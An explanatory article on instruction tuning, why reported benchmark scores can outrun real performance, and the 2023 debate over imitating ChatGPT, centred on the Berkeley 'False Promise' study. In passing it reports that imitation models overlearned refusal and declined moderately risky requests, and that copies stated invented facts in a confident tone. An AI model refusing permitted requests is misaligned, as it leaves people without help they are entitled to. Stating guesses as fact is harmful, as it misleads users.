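# Why instruction-tuned language models can score better than they perform, and the debate over imitating proprietary models

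## What instruction tuning is, and what a reported score claims

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on example requests and answers so that it does what a person asks. It turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers usually announce such a model with a table of test scores, and since early 2023 those tables have often shown small, cheap models scoring close to much stronger ones. Users have often been less impressed than the scores would suggest. Researchers have proposed several causes: test questions leaking into the training data, training on material that closely resembles the test, judges rewarding a confident style, and developers publishing their best results. Another possible cause is training on a stronger model's answers, which may pass on its style more fully than its ability.

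### From base model to assistant

A base model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. This objective doesn't specifically reward answering questions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, mostly responded to plain instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used the term "instruction tuning" for training on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They tuned a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on more than 60 datasets, then tested it on types of task left out of the tuning. When neither model was shown worked examples first, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

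Most later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answer to a request token by token. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the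 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Later recipes keep the same order but change the parts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one that begins with supervised fine-tuning, which, according to *WildTrace* (2026), is meant to teach a model to follow instructions in the desired format and style. Next, direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then uses a fixed rule instead of a reward model, such as a check that the final number in a maths solution is right. The amount of data used in post-training, which covers everything after the base model's own training, has also grown. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) put it at up to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much as all of GPT-3's original training.

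### Learning from another model's answers

In late 2022, Wang and colleagues showed how to instruction-tune a model with very few human demonstrations, which cost money to collect. They wrote 175 sample tasks, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, and had it write new ones with inputs and answers. After a filter removed near-duplicates, about 52,000 instructions remained. One of the team checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. The score measures overlap in wording with a reference answer. New knowledge can hardly explain the gain, since no stronger model supplied any of the data, and GPT-3 had mostly learned to answer in the expected form and then stop.

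In a side test, the team replaced the answers with ones from a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and human ratings improved by another 10%. Training a model on a stronger one's outputs, known as imitation, became the main idea of 2023. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. People now mostly call this distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word once meant only matching the teacher's full probability distribution, which an outside customer cannot see. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local imitation, which copies a teacher on one task, from broad imitation, which copies it across every kind of request.

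Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023. They collected 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003 for under $500, then spent under $100 more to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model Meta had released weeks earlier. Five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Allowing only for sampling error, Alpaca's true win rate could be between about 43% and 58%. The requests covered emails, social media posts and office tasks, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small and narrow. They also warned that Alpaca made things up more than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

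Vicuna followed on 30 March. A group from several universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing site. The model became famous for the claim in its announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), that it achieved "more than 90%" of the quality of ChatGPT.

The figure came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which both wrote the questions and scored the answers. The group picked 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 was given Vicuna's answer and a rival's, and scored each out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna totalled 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

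A ratio of marks out of ten overstates the lower-scoring model's relative quality, because a fluent answer earns several marks almost regardless of its content. LLaMA-13B, with no tuning, totalled 513 when paired with Vicuna, which by the same arithmetic would give it roughly 74% of ChatGPT's quality. Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 saw alongside Vicuna's. GPT-4 rated Vicuna equal to or better than ChatGPT on only 45% of questions. LMSYS had marked the 90% figure with an asterisk and a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and had said that the model was weak at reasoning and mathematics.

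The claim spread anyway, and some people drew large conclusions from it. The best-known example is an internal Google memo from early April 2023. Daniel (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis disagreed with the memo but published it in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). Sernau argued, roughly, that thousands of outsiders could try ideas faster than a company could retrain a giant model, because LLaMA's weights had leaked, fine-tuning cost about $100 and took less than a day, and good training data were free. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was comparable in quality.

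The argument depends on the claim "comparable in quality", and the evidence for that was thin. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". He also relied on Koala, a Berkeley model whose answers people liked at least as much as ChatGPT's more than half the time. Imitation seemed to give another reason to think that proprietary models (those that companies offer only as a service) would soon have no advantage. The reasoning was that a company selling access to a model has to let customers see its outputs, and anyone who collects enough of them can train a copy. Gudibande and colleagues tested that idea and found that their imitation models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the copied data did not heavily cover.

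Imitation has since become routine, even in serious research efforts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists teacher-guided transfer among the later stages of recent systems. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every step of building a model family at the Allen Institute for AI. Much of their supervised data consists of answers they generated with other developers' models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1.

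### Three ways of producing a score

A fixed-answer benchmark is a set of questions with answers decided in advance, and a program counts how many the model gets right. Examples include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can only measure work that ends in a short answer.

In a paired comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two well-known versions, both built by Vicuna's makers. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers; the site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first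 month. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge answers to 80 two-turn questions, either by comparing them in pairs or, more cheaply, by marking a single answer out of 10. Where both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 predicts what people prefer, but people may not prefer the correct answer, since both human and model judges can be swayed by length and polish.

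When developers can check a model's work by running it, they use tests. The model writes code, and the code passes or fails. Benchmarks of this kind cover short functions (HumanEval), competition problems (LiveCodeBench) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-bench). Tests can miss errors that their authors didn't anticipate.

Release tables set all these numbers side by side. Ettinger and colleagues recorded scores after each stage of tuning for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, and the numbers do not move together:

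| Benchmark | Scoring | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | fixed answers | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AIME 2025 | fixed answers | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | tests run on code | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | win rate, model judge | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the AIME score, but the win rate fell by ten points and MMLU barely changed. Whether this last stage produced a better model depends on how the model will be used.

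### Real performance, and usefulness

A model's real performance is how well it does on unseen work of the kind that readers take its score to represent. A score of 58 on AIME 2025 supports a claim about competition mathematics. If the model also scores 58 on a new competition of equal difficulty, the original score was accurate, even if the model is bad at unrelated work such as drafting leases.

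A model's usefulness depends on what people ask for, how much a mistake would harm them and how long they need to check the answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing made up 46% of what OpenAI's customers requested, while classification and questions about a supplied text, both common in academic benchmarks, together made up about 6%. They also tuned versions of GPT-3 on public collections of academic tasks. Contractors preferred these versions to a common baseline in 27% and 30% of comparisons, and preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline in 73%. A model can therefore have all the ability its benchmark measures and still disappoint users who want something the benchmark does not cover. Their complaint is fair, but it does not show that the score was inflated.

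### Taking a score apart

It helps to write a reported score as a sum:

**reported score = ability on the intended task + gain from leaked items + gain from practice on similar items + judge effects + selection effects + noise**

This is a way to keep track of the terms, not a measured law. The terms can interact, some can be negative, and a single score is not enough to determine them.

Leaked items are benchmark questions that appear in the training data, either exactly or reworded. This is usually called contamination. Developers try to filter these questions out. For example, Ettinger and colleagues removed training examples that contained at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences. This rule catches copies but can miss questions that were thoroughly reworded.

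Benchmark-adjacent training is practice on items similar to a benchmark's, without any of the test questions. The reinforcement learning data in *OLMo-Detect* combine the official training sets of two maths benchmarks with prompts in the style of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Hassid and colleagues trained networks from scratch on only worked problems, using datasets whose makers had filtered out benchmark questions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% on AIME 2024, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 51% on a version of LiveCodeBench. Counterparts that started from a normal base model scored 8 to 20 points higher.

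That 43% reflects genuine ability if AIME is used to measure competition mathematics, but mostly practice if readers take it as a sign of general reasoning, because the model had trained on almost nothing except maths problems. The distinction between ability and practice depends on what the score is claimed to show, and much of the argument over benchmarks is about where to draw it.

A lower score on an unfamiliar test doesn't settle the matter either. The Olmo model in the table scored 88.8 on IFEval, which its developers used while building it, and 39.7 on IFBench, a similar test that they held back. Tuning the model for IFEval may explain part of the drop. But Google's Gemma 3 fell from 85.4 to 31.3, so IFBench may be harder, or both developers may have tuned their models for IFEval.

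Judge effects are points that an answer gains or loses for traits other than how well it does the task. Selection effects arise when a developer tries many versions, settings or benchmarks and publishes the best result. Noise is the variation in scores when the same test is run again. Across 14 models, Ettinger and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 0.2 points on MMLU, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point lead on GPQA is very weak evidence that one model is better.

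### The share of the gap closed

Imitation claims need a measure that starts from what the student could do before. The share of the gap closed is

**(student score − base score) ÷ (teacher score − base score)**

Suppose the base model scores 40, the student 58 and the teacher 70. The student has closed 18 points of the 30-point gap between the base model and the teacher, or 60%. A Vicuna-style ratio would be 58 ÷ 70, or 83%, because it also counts what the base model could already do. Now suppose that on new questions of equal difficulty the base model and the teacher still score 40 and 70, but the student scores 46. The share of the gap it closed drops to 20%, and leakage or practice probably accounted for most of the 12 points it lost. When the gap between the teacher and the base model is tiny, noise can change this share greatly.

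The same calculation can be done for Vicuna-13B, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, using figures from Zheng and colleagues. On MMLU the base model scored 47.0, Vicuna 52.1 and GPT-3.5 70.0, so Vicuna closed about 22% of the gap. On MT-Bench the scores were 2.61, 6.39 and 7.94, so it closed about 71%. Part of the difference comes from how the tests were set up. The MMLU test included five worked examples, which show a base model how to respond, while MT-Bench required untuned LLaMA to hold a conversation, which it had never learned to do. Learning this is a real gain, but GPT-3 could largely make it without a teacher. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 closed 97% of the gap between its own score and InstructGPT's by training on text it had generated itself.

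Researchers can isolate the gain from leaked test questions by planting some in the training data. Comparing scores on the old questions with scores on new, equally difficult ones measures the combined effect of leakage and practice. Changing an answer's style while keeping its content fixed isolates the effect of style on a judge's ratings. Complete records of runs and submissions show whether a reported score was selected from several attempts, and repeated runs measure noise. To find out whether a student model gained ability from its teacher, researchers have to keep the base model fixed, vary the teacher's data, and test the student on tasks that the data did not cover.

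## The 2023 Berkeley experiment on imitating ChatGPT

In April 2023 Geng, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released Koala, the chatbot that Sernau cited in his memo. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations and other public data. Training took six hours, and such a run typically cost less than $100. Sernau relied on the group's favourable comparison with ChatGPT, which used ratings from about 100 crowd workers. The group suggested that better datasets might improve open models more than greater size would. They also noticed that Koala invented facts in a very confident tone, and wondered whether small models learn a large model's confident style before its accuracy.

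A month later, the same seven people and an eighth gave the opposite advice in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained a series of ChatGPT copies and tested them much more widely. Crowd workers liked the copies, but on standard benchmarks, copies trained on general conversations did no better than the LLaMA model they started from. The team told open-source developers to work on better base models instead. In 2024 the team presented a revised version as a spotlight poster at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. It adds a maths benchmark and a summarization task, and the numbers below come from it.

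### Building the copies

The team needed ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests, and collected them without paying OpenAI by using answers that users had already posted online. They took about 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, the site that also supplied Vicuna's data, and kept roughly 50,000 after removing repeated queries and non-English conversations. They added some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus built to compare it with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers with ChatGPT bots. Together these made up ShareGPT-Mix, the broad imitation dataset. Its queries are quite varied, with the average query scoring 8% on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, against the query most like it, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset of similar size. In a hand-checked sample of 50 ShareGPT queries, about 31% asked for a new piece of text, 16% asked general questions,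 16% involved code and 4% asked for a summary.

The team built the targeted dataset, NQ-synthetic, for a single benchmark, Natural Questions, which tests short factual answers about subjects with Wikipedia pages, such as who owns the rights to "Baby Shark". They took ten questions from the benchmark's validation set (questions meant for checking a model during development), showed ChatGPT five of them at random, and asked for more like them, repeating this until they had about 6,000. For summarization, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from a dataset called tl;dr, then tested the trained models on text from a different source, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

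The Berkeley researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and two LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They trained each model for one pass through its data, to predict only ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

For the human ratings, 71 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk made blind paired comparisons between ChatGPT and a copy on 255 requests. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The team had dropped requests that closely resembled the training data. They also dropped non-English and coding requests, which they thought crowd workers could not judge reliably. That was reasonable, but it removed coding tasks, where running the code makes a wrong answer easy to expose. The team also had GPT-4 judge responses to the same requests.

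The four main benchmarks were MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval and GSM8K (school maths word problems). The prompts for all but HumanEval included worked examples.

### High ratings and flat benchmarks

The workers judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's, so they preferred ChatGPT on only about 30% of requests. The 70% includes ties, which Gudibande and colleagues did not report separately, so it does not show how often the workers preferred the copy. Two identical models would each get 70% against the other if raters called 40% of pairs a tie. With 255 requests, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way.

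Adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings. GPT-4's verdicts followed the same pattern, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

As the team trained the 13-billion-parameter model on more of ShareGPT-Mix, up to 150 million tokens, its scores on all four benchmarks stayed flat or fell below those of plain LLaMA. Using a larger base model, however, steadily raised both benchmark scores and ratings. Most developers that spring relied on ratings alone, and by that measure the team's model also nearly matched ChatGPT.

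### Broad and targeted imitation compared

The study's clearest evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of data. The figures below for the share of the gap closed are calculated from the team's scores. The Natural Questions score counts exact matches with a reference answer. The summarization score, ROUGE-1, measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model and imitation data | Natural Questions | Share of gap closed | Summarization | Share of gap closed |
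|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, none | 17 | | 22.18 | |
| LLaMA-7B, broad | 10 | −50% | 28.69 | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B, targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.21 | 40% |
| LLaMA-13B, none | 20 | | 27.25 | |
| LLaMA-13B, broad | 15 | −45% | 30.66 | 27% |
| LLaMA-13B, targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.64 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | 39.89 | |

On Natural Questions, broad imitation of ChatGPT lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 short examples from ChatGPT raised the score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. A model can therefore improve by training on ChatGPT's outputs, but whether it does depends on which outputs it gets and how the test relates to them.

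That comparison changes several things at once, though. The NQ-synthetic examples match the test in format as well as subject, since each is a lower-case question followed by an answer of a few words. A model trained on ShareGPT to reply in full paragraphs can lose points on Natural Questions even when its answer is correct. The test prompt also limited answers to "one to two words at most", so a model that had become better at following instructions might cut short a correct three-word answer. ChatGPT's score of 31 may also be too low, because it took the same test and its replies are at least as wordy.

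The training and test material also overlap somewhat. One of the ten starting questions, about who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in the film *High Society*, is also a worked example in the test prompt. Ten questions are too few to change the score much. A larger worry is that ChatGPT could have reproduced other benchmark questions from memory when the team asked it for similar ones. The team removed duplicates within the new questions but does not describe checking them against the test set.

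The team did not train a control LLaMA model on the same kind of short questions with answers written by people. If that model had also scored 27, the gain would not have depended on using ChatGPT's answers. Without that comparison, the 64% is best read as the combined effect of format, practice and ChatGPT's knowledge.

The summarization results fit the study's main finding less well. At 7 billion parameters, broad imitation closed 37% of the gap, almost as much as the 40% from targeted data, even though few of the shared conversations asked for summaries. Gudibande and colleagues call this a slight improvement, and their text still has a sentence from the 2023 version about broad imitation failing to help on every benchmark they measured. The gain looks smaller on stricter measures. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, the broad 13-billion-parameter copy closed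 only 5% of the gap, against 33% for the targeted one. Part of the gain in single-word matches may come from writing summaries of about the right length.

### What the copies did learn

To find out why raters liked them so much, the team measured how closely the copies resembled ChatGPT on the surface. They compared each model's answer with one from ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, they also compared that ChatGPT answer with a second one, and the similarity between the two gives a rough upper limit. The last column below applies the share-of-the-gap formula, with this upper limit as the teacher's score.

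| Measure | LLaMA | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
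| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The copies closed between 77% and 100% of the gap in style, and made much of this progress by 20 million tokens. That fits with the ratings, which rose early and then levelled off.

In one example, the team asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT gave a short overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, and most of it was correct. The copy's answer had the same parts in the same order, but its explanation was wrong throughout. For example, it said that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. Someone who didn't know the subject would have had a hard time telling which answer was better.

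The team concluded that the copies' style had misled the raters. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They didn't show raters the same content in two styles, or have experts check the 255 pairs for errors the raters had missed. Another explanation is that the raters were mostly right. Many ordinary requests, like drafting a letter or suggesting names for a shop, don't need much rare knowledge. On those, a 13-billion-parameter copy could be about as useful as ChatGPT while still being much worse at maths and trivia. Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

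Copying ChatGPT's manner also had a benefit. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out abusive language, the copies became less toxic as the team added data, because they learned to decline in the way ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT carefully to behave this way, and the copies picked up much of that behaviour with almost no extra work. On a different test, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found in *How Far Can Camels Go* that training on ShareGPT cut the share of toxic outputs from LLaMA-13B from 82.6% to 2.5%, below ChatGPT's own rate. They suspected that their models had overlearned refusal and were turning down anything moderately risky.

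### Why copying might add so little knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues explain their results with the view, common by then, that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and skill from pre-training, its original training on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then mostly teaches the model how to use what it has already learned. LLaMA-13B had trained on a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the size of the largest imitation dataset, so fine-tuning on those chats was unlikely to add much to what it knew.

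The same view implies that imitation can do harm. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in an April 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He described a model's knowledge as a kind of graph of facts. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to answer correctly. If the data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and that fact is not in the graph, the model learns to give an answer it has no basis for, even though the answer in the data is correct. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs would therefore make things up more often.

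Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had worked out the logic earlier for models that copy human experts. Suppose an expert's words x depend on some fact h that the expert knows and the model doesn't. A model that matches the expert's words as well as possible will produce them with probability

**P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)**

where the sum runs over every value that h might have. Drawing an answer from this formula is the same as guessing h and then speaking as if the guess were an observation. Say a model gives 60% odds to Dar es Salaam being Tanzania's capital and 40% to Dodoma. Experts just name the capital. The model that imitates them best will therefore state flatly that it is Dar es Salaam in 60% of its answers and that it is Dodoma in the rest, and will never mention a doubt. Gao thought reinforcement learning might help, since a model that is consistently overconfident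 earns less reward, and Schulman proposed it for the same purpose. The team also cites Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, who had puzzled over why reinforcement learning should beat copying demonstrations in the first place.

In the Berkeley data, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99%, as expected if Gao's argument is right. The drop in Natural Questions scores would also fit, although a change of format could explain it too. The team never compared how confident the imitation models sounded with how often they were right, which would have been a more direct test.

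The targeted result supports the first half of the theory, but it also complicates the study's conclusion. The training probably helped LLaMA-13B give answers it could already have produced in a form that counted, since 6,000 trivia questions are unlikely to have taught it the answers to many different ones. If so, the model already had enough knowledge to score 27, and its untuned score of 20 understated that knowledge. Some of what the team called a capabilities gap was then a difference in how well each model's answers reflected its knowledge.

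### Whether the flat lines hold up

Two other teams trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations within weeks of the Berkeley study, and neither found flat scores on every test. Zheng and colleagues, who made Vicuna, tried three amounts of data on the 7-billion-parameter model. Plain LLaMA scored 35.2 on MMLU. Its score rose to 37.3 with about 5 million tokens of selected conversations, 44.1 with 184 million and 47.1 with 370 million. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0, so the three trained models closed 6%, 26% and 34% of the gap between plain LLaMA and GPT-3.5.

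Their GPT-4 judge scored the three models almost the same, at 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00 out of 10, compared with 2.74 for plain LLaMA. This matches the Berkeley finding that a small amount of data is enough to score well with a judge. But unlike in the Berkeley experiment, the benchmark scores kept improving after the judge's scores had stopped.

Wang and colleagues, a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained LLaMA-13B on twelve instruction datasets one at a time. ShareGPT alone had these effects:

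| Test | LLaMA-13B | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| Big-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| HumanEval (code, best of ten tries) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |

The large negative number at the bottom is partly due to the small gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on that test, but the score still fell by nearly 13 points. The rest of the table suggests that the Berkeley team were roughly right about the size of the effect but too absolute about its direction, since broad imitation did close a small part of the gap, usually well under a third.

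No one has established why the three teams' results differ. The amount of data can't fully explain it, since the Berkeley team's 150 million tokens are close to the 184 million that gave Vicuna-7B a gain of nine points. The teams also cleaned their data differently and used different training settings and prompts. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, which may have lowered plain LLaMA's score and made tuning look more effective. Zheng and colleagues gave five, as the Berkeley team did, so their gains conflict more seriously with the Berkeley results.

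### Format, contamination and other doubts

The Berkeley team suspected that their scores fell because of a mismatch between chatty training data and terse benchmarks. The drop on TyDi QA also suggests this, since its questions come with a passage containing the answer, so missing facts can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues blamed forgetting, because the training data had little text in other languages. They also trained a model on Open Assistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote without a teacher model, and the score fell almost as far, to 33.4. The damage therefore seems to come from conversational data in general. It can be avoided, since the score recovered to 45.6, slightly above where it started, when Wang's team mixed ShareGPT with other chat, code and academic datasets.

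The Open Assistant model, trained on human conversations, comes close to a control that the Berkeley study lacked. Those conversations raised MMLU by only one point and GSM8K by half a point, while ShareGPT raised them by 7 and 12.5. The datasets differ in size and content, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that ChatGPT's answers taught the model more than how to chat.

Gudibande and colleagues raise a different doubt about their own results. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what ChatGPT trained on, and if its training data included benchmark questions, part of the gap they measured came from that leak rather than from ability. A leak would affect the size of the share of the gap that imitation closed more than its direction. If leaked questions accounted for two of ChatGPT's 31 points on Natural Questions, targeted imitation would have closed 78% of the gap instead of 64%, and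 broad imitation −56% instead of −45%. The flat and falling curves would remain, because they compare each copy with its own base model. Wang and colleagues had the same worry about their tests, but pointed out that human and model judges, whose rankings are harder to distort in this way, also placed ChatGPT well above their best model.

The study used size as a proxy for base model quality and compared only three models. The smallest, GPT-2, was also an older design with different training data, so the curve from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters reflects other improvements as well as size. Wang and colleagues held size near 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned four base models on the same mixture of instruction data. The average score across their tests was 22.2 for OPT, 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2. OPT and Pythia were pre-trained on at most 300 billion tokens, LLaMA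 on a trillion and LLaMA-2 on two trillion. Base quality therefore matters a great deal, and at a fixed size it probably depends largely on how much text the model was trained on.

The team used plain supervised training to copy answers that users happened to have posted. It didn't try choosing queries more cleverly or using the teacher's judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning, though it mentions that either might work better. In later years, developers had much more success with data that included a teacher's written reasoning. The lack of improvement over 150 million tokens of casual chat is therefore good evidence about imitation with that kind of data, but fairly weak evidence about imitation in general.

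### A milder verdict, and the advice that came with it

Gudibande and colleagues softened their conclusion between the May 2023 version of the paper and the ICLR version, though they kept "false promise" in the title. The first abstract calls model imitation "a false promise". In the second, they grant that imitation can help a model follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but write that it falls short of its full promise in many ways. They first described building better base models as the "highest leverage action", and later as the "higher" leverage one. They also changed their claim that matching ChatGPT broadly by imitation "would require" enormous datasets to say that it "may require" extremely large ones.

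On one point, the 2024 abstract is stricter than the 2023 version. In 2023 the team wrote that an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data could bridge the gap, but in 2024 they wrote that more imitation data alone could not. No run in either version used more than 150 million tokens, so neither claim is a measured result. In the body of the paper, they wrote more carefully that matching ChatGPT from a weak base model would take a dataset far closer in scale to those used in pre-training, and that it was unclear whether this was feasible or worth the trouble. Developers have since moved a long way toward that scale, if Hassid and colleagues are right that post-training now uses up to hundreds of billions of tokens.

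The advice to build better base models goes well beyond the data. The team found that, for general-purpose copies, a larger base model raised scores and more chat data did not. But "leverage" also depends on cost, which they didn't compare. Fine-tuning Koala cost less than $100, while pre-training a competitive base model cost far more than most of the people they were advising could afford. For those people, the practical choice was to wait for a company like Meta to release a better one, which it soon did.

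Even on scores alone, whether the advice to build better base models is right depends on what the developer wants. In the team's results, the 7-billion-parameter model with targeted data scored 22 on Natural Questions and 29.21 on summarization. Plain LLaMA-13B, with nearly twice the parameters, scored 20 and 27.25. Someone who needed a model for one known task would have done better to collect examples than to use a larger model. The argument for better base models holds for developers who want a general assistant and can't predict what people will ask it. Wang and colleagues disagreed with the study on this point. Each dataset in their experiments improved different skills, so they expected imitation to achieve a lot if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

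The commercial advice follows more directly from the results. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a company with a much stronger base model had little to fear from copies, contrary to what Sernau's memo implied. A company that had only fine-tuned a publicly available model on its own private data was in a weaker position. A rival could fine-tune the same model on the product's answers to reproduce its behaviour, and the style measurements suggest that this would not take very many answers.

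## Later experiments on learning from a stronger model

After the Berkeley study, other teams changed the kind of data, the base model or the task, and several got much larger gains from imitation. The largest gains came from training on reasoning traces, the written intermediate steps a model produces before its answer.

### Explanations, mixtures and a thousand good answers

In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft tried richer data in *Orca*, prompting ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning. They trained LLaMA-13B, one of the Berkeley team's base models, on about five million of the resulting answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Orca scored about twice as high as Vicuna-13B on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna had the same base model, so the data must explain most of the difference. But the explanations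 may account for only part of the gain, because Orca's data was also far larger and its requests came from a collection of academic tasks, which look much more like a benchmark than Vicuna's ShareGPT conversations do.

Wang and colleagues compared twelve instruction datasets and got their best single-dataset maths result without a teacher model, using a collection of academic questions with short reasoning steps written by people. Training on it raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, closing 41% of the gap to ChatGPT, while ShareGPT closed 20%. Part of the gain came from GSM8K's own training questions, which the collection includes. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same model won 6% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, while the ShareGPT model won 70.5%. A developer choosing by win rate would have rejected the better maths model. A mixture of seven datasets, which the team used for its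 Tülu models, kept most of both gains, scoring 40.5 on GSM8K and winning 56.5% of comparisons.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how little fine-tuning data a developer needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They judged its answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

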